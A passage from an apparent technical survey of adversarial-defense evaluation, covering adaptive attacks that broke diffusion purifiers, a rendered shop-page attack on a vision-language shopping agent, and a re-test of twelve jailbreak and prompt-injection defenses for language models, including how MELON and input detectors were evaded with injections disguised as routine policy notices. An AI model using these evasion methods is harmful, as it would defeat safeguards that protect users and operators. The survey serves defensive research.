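Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. For example, an attack that can change pixels without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the search is probably failing. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had started to treat the absence of these signs as proof of a sound defense, even though a flawed defense can show none of them.

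Researchers began testing their defenses against informed attackers, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

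### Diffusion purification, tested again

Diffusion purification adds random noise, and computing gradients through its many denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so it looked like it might withstand an attacker who knows the defense. The original tests of DiffPure used an approximate gradient for the whole process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found a better approximation by removing the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with changes of up to 8/255. DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion.

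| Purifier | Attacked with BPDA | Attacked with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

BPDA defeated JPEG compression, but testing with it greatly overstated the strength of these purifiers. With the gradient method that DiffPure's designers had used, the same kind of attack left 74.4% accuracy. A defense tested against an "adaptive" attack can therefore still look almost twice as accurate as it is. Later in 2023, *DiffAttack* lowered accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet compared with the best earlier attacks.

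Randomness had inflated the results in another way. Most evaluations purified each attacked image once, but Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and get different noise each time. Suppose purification fails 15% of the time on a given image. A single test will probably count that image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, chance of succeeding at least once.

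*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counted an image as safe only if every purified copy passed, and corrected errors in earlier attacks' gradient calculations. Accuracy under attack fell below 17.2%. The special techniques in DiffAttack and DiffHammer made attacks weaker than a standard attack with correct gradients. Kassis and colleagues explain this by proving that the standard attack acts on the diffusion model itself, steering it to redraw the image as something the classifier gets wrong. Nie and colleagues proved that noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, but their proof does not rule out this kind of attack because it does not cover mistakes by the network that removes the noise.

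Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored part of the protection. Kassis and colleagues then switched to smooth changes across whole regions of an image, and accuracy fell to about 0% even with voting. This attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much any one pixel can change, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. That difference hardly matters to a defender, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep pixel changes within a limit.

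A newer type of purifier has done much better. The purifier in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image in small steps toward what a diffusion model predicts at several noise levels. Its strongest version also uses a model of what attacks typically add to an image. Under the smooth attack from DiffBreak, a standard purifier scored 0%, Wesego and Rooshenas's earlier method 85%, and the new one 90%.

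There are good reasons to expect these figures to fall. The designers ran the test themselves, on only 64 images. One of their main attacks took 20 steps and approximated the gradient, while Lee and Kim had used 200 steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran a different attack that followed the whole process, the version of TARO without the attack model scored 71%, compared with 88% under the approximate attack. The strongest version stayed at 87.5%. An outside group could settle whether this is real progress by repeating the test with a larger budget.

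Text purifiers have not yet faced this kind of scrutiny. According to the June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, no published adaptive attack had broken the two main diffusion-based ones, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. Given what happened with image purifiers, that is weak evidence of their robustness.

### Purifying a web page for a shopping agent

The tests on classifiers used small pictures, each with one subject. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B a rendered shop page with five product photos and asked it to pick a named product. The attacker tried to make the model choose one of the wrong products and could change that product's photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable.

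Divide-and-Conquer is a purifier that adds more noise where the vision model's activations are strongest. SSNI, like DiffCAP, chooses a noise level for each image. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker knew only the model and when the attacker also knew the filter. The researchers used 60 pages, except for SSNI and DiffCAP, where they used 20.

| Filter | Points lost on clean pages | Filter unknown to attacker | Filter known to attacker |
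|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression and plain noise protected the agent mainly while the attacker was unaware of them. Purification with more noise lost only 8 points when the attacker knew about it, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by about 2 more points. SSNI, which sets the noise level based on the image, did not help. It set almost the same level for attacked photos as for clean ones, because it does not distinguish smooth, visible changes from ordinary content.

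Lin and colleagues describe the right-hand column as an upper bound, and the 80.8% could well fall. Their attack ran for 60 steps and averaged over two random draws at each step, while Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 draws. The test also used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval runs from 71% to 90%.

The same paper suggests that purification can preserve text better than the DiffPure results implied. On questions about text in photographs, Divide-and-Conquer lowered the score by 35.7 points when it shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels, but by only 4.0 points when it purified the full-size image in overlapping tiles and took a vote over 20 copies. Each copy took about 1.4 seconds, so 20 copies would add 28 seconds per image if they ran one after another.

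Keeping a filter's exact setting secret also helps less if the attacker can guess the type of filter. Lin and colleagues first prepared attacks to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95, and a defender using quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy on the text questions. When they added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%.

### Twelve defenses for language models

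Gradients are much less useful for attacking a language model through text, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that other kinds of search work well enough. The paper re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success close to zero.

All their automated attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one works against the defended model, keeps the best and uses them to propose new ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful candidates. In another, reinforcement learning updates the weights of the model that writes them. The researchers also tried gradient-based attacks, which they found unreliable, and held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defense, they chose the method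 they thought most likely to succeed.

| Type of defense | Defense | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | over 95 |
| Prompting | RPO | 98 |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100 |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90 |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden tests | MELON | 95 |

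The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attackers got past it in every trial. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The attackers' search succeeded 76% of the time before they knew how MELON worked. Once they knew, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore the planted instruction if its task was to summarize a file.

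The four detectors are the closest to input filters, although they block suspicious text instead of deleting part of it. They failed because many successful injections looked like routine business messages. One was a notice that company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a temporary tracking file. A detector strict enough to catch that sentence would also block many legitimate messages. DataFilter, which does delete text, had a similar weakness.

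Circuit Breakers is the closest of the twelve defenses to suppression inside a model, because it trains the model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. It did no better than the others, but it changes the weights permanently, so we can't infer from this result how well a projection applied while the model runs would work.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because each test followed the setup of the original paper. The attacker in these tests was also well equipped. The search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger sending one email to someone's assistant would not get. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against careless attackers, but they found that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks.

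Their main advice is to stop relying on fixed collections of old attacks, since a defense can easily overfit to them. Designers should try to break their own defense by hand, publish the code and make it easy for others to test attacks on it. Companies should tell human testers exactly how the defense works. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in only 69%, so surviving an automated attack is not strong evidence that a defense is robust. They also warn against leaving a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded, because attackers can fool the judge.

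### Where each defense is exposed

Few studies have tested suppression inside a model against attackers who know about it. Such attackers can shape the model's activations so that the defense misses the attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that about a quarter of informed attacks survived AVERT's removal step. Those attacks recalculated the directions AVERT removes only once every ten changes to the image, so a more thorough search might succeed more often. ASTRA lost most of its protection against informed attackers in its designers' own test. Hufe and colleagues and Steinberg and Gal, whose methods are the clearest examples of suppressing a text channel inside a model, did not test them with adaptive attacks.

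There are so few tests that a comparison has to rest partly on how the two kinds of defense work. An attacker's gradient calculation can leave out a filter, either because the filter rounds and deletes data or because the operator keeps it secret. The measured benefit is small once the attacker knows what the filter does. JPEG compression is not differentiable, but an informed attacker still reduced the shopping agent's accuracy to 8.3%. Secrecy helped more, as accuracy with the same filter was 40% when the attacker was unaware of it.

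A filter may also receive a different version of the input than the model does, and Trail of Bits has exploited this difference in practice. Projection avoids the problem by design because it operates inside the model.

However, projection gives a white-box attacker an exact gradient. If g is the gradient at the projected activation, the gradient at the original activation is

g − (g·u)u

With u = (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier worked example, and g = (1, 0), this gives (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along u. The calculation therefore points the attacker toward directions that the defender left open. The same happens with head ablation, because the gradient flows through the remaining heads. How often a harmful input exists along those other directions depends on the model, and only an attack can measure it.

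This disadvantage matters most for images and audio. For typed text, the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study got better results by proposing and scoring whole sentences, which works whether or not a defense is differentiable, so a projection and a filter should be about equally vulnerable to it.

A fixed projection removes only the directions the defender found in advance, and a filter catches only the patterns its designer anticipated. For example, Steinberg and Gal's models could still read some text after projection, and text detectors miss injections that resemble office policy. Filters for something exactly defined, such as invisible tag characters, don't have this limit.

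### When two defenses are better than one

Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 known attacks and a projection also stops 90. Using both still stops only 90 if they miss the same ten, but stops all 100 if they miss no attacks in common. If their failures are independent, we would expect one attack to get through.

An adaptive attacker can keep trying new wordings and needs only one that gets past both the filter and the projection. Suppose one wording in 20 gets past the filter and one in 20 gets past the projection. If these failures are unrelated, one in 400 gets past both, so the attacker needs about 400 attempts on average, compared with 20 against either defense alone. This could protect a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests, but it would not stop someone with a copy of the model, who can make 400 attempts in minutes.

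Measured results for combining defenses are mostly discouraging. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that a combination is usually not much stronger than its best member. Blurring words and disabling CLIP's text-reading heads both target the same printed letters, and using them together worked no better than blurring alone.

Stacking has more promise when getting past one defense makes an attack easier for the other to catch. AVERT's gate and removal step may work this way, since in a small test, images designed to get past both rarely worked even on the undefended model. A purifier might also complement a text detector by forcing the attacker to make larger, clearer changes, which the detector could find if they took the form of readable words. This is only an argument so far, and smooth changes that contain no words might get past both.

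Each added defense also reduces the model's utility. If one defense retains 98% of it and another retains 95%, and their losses are independent, the two together will retain about 93%. A defender can justify that loss only by attacking the combination, because testing each defense separately does not show whether one input can beat both.
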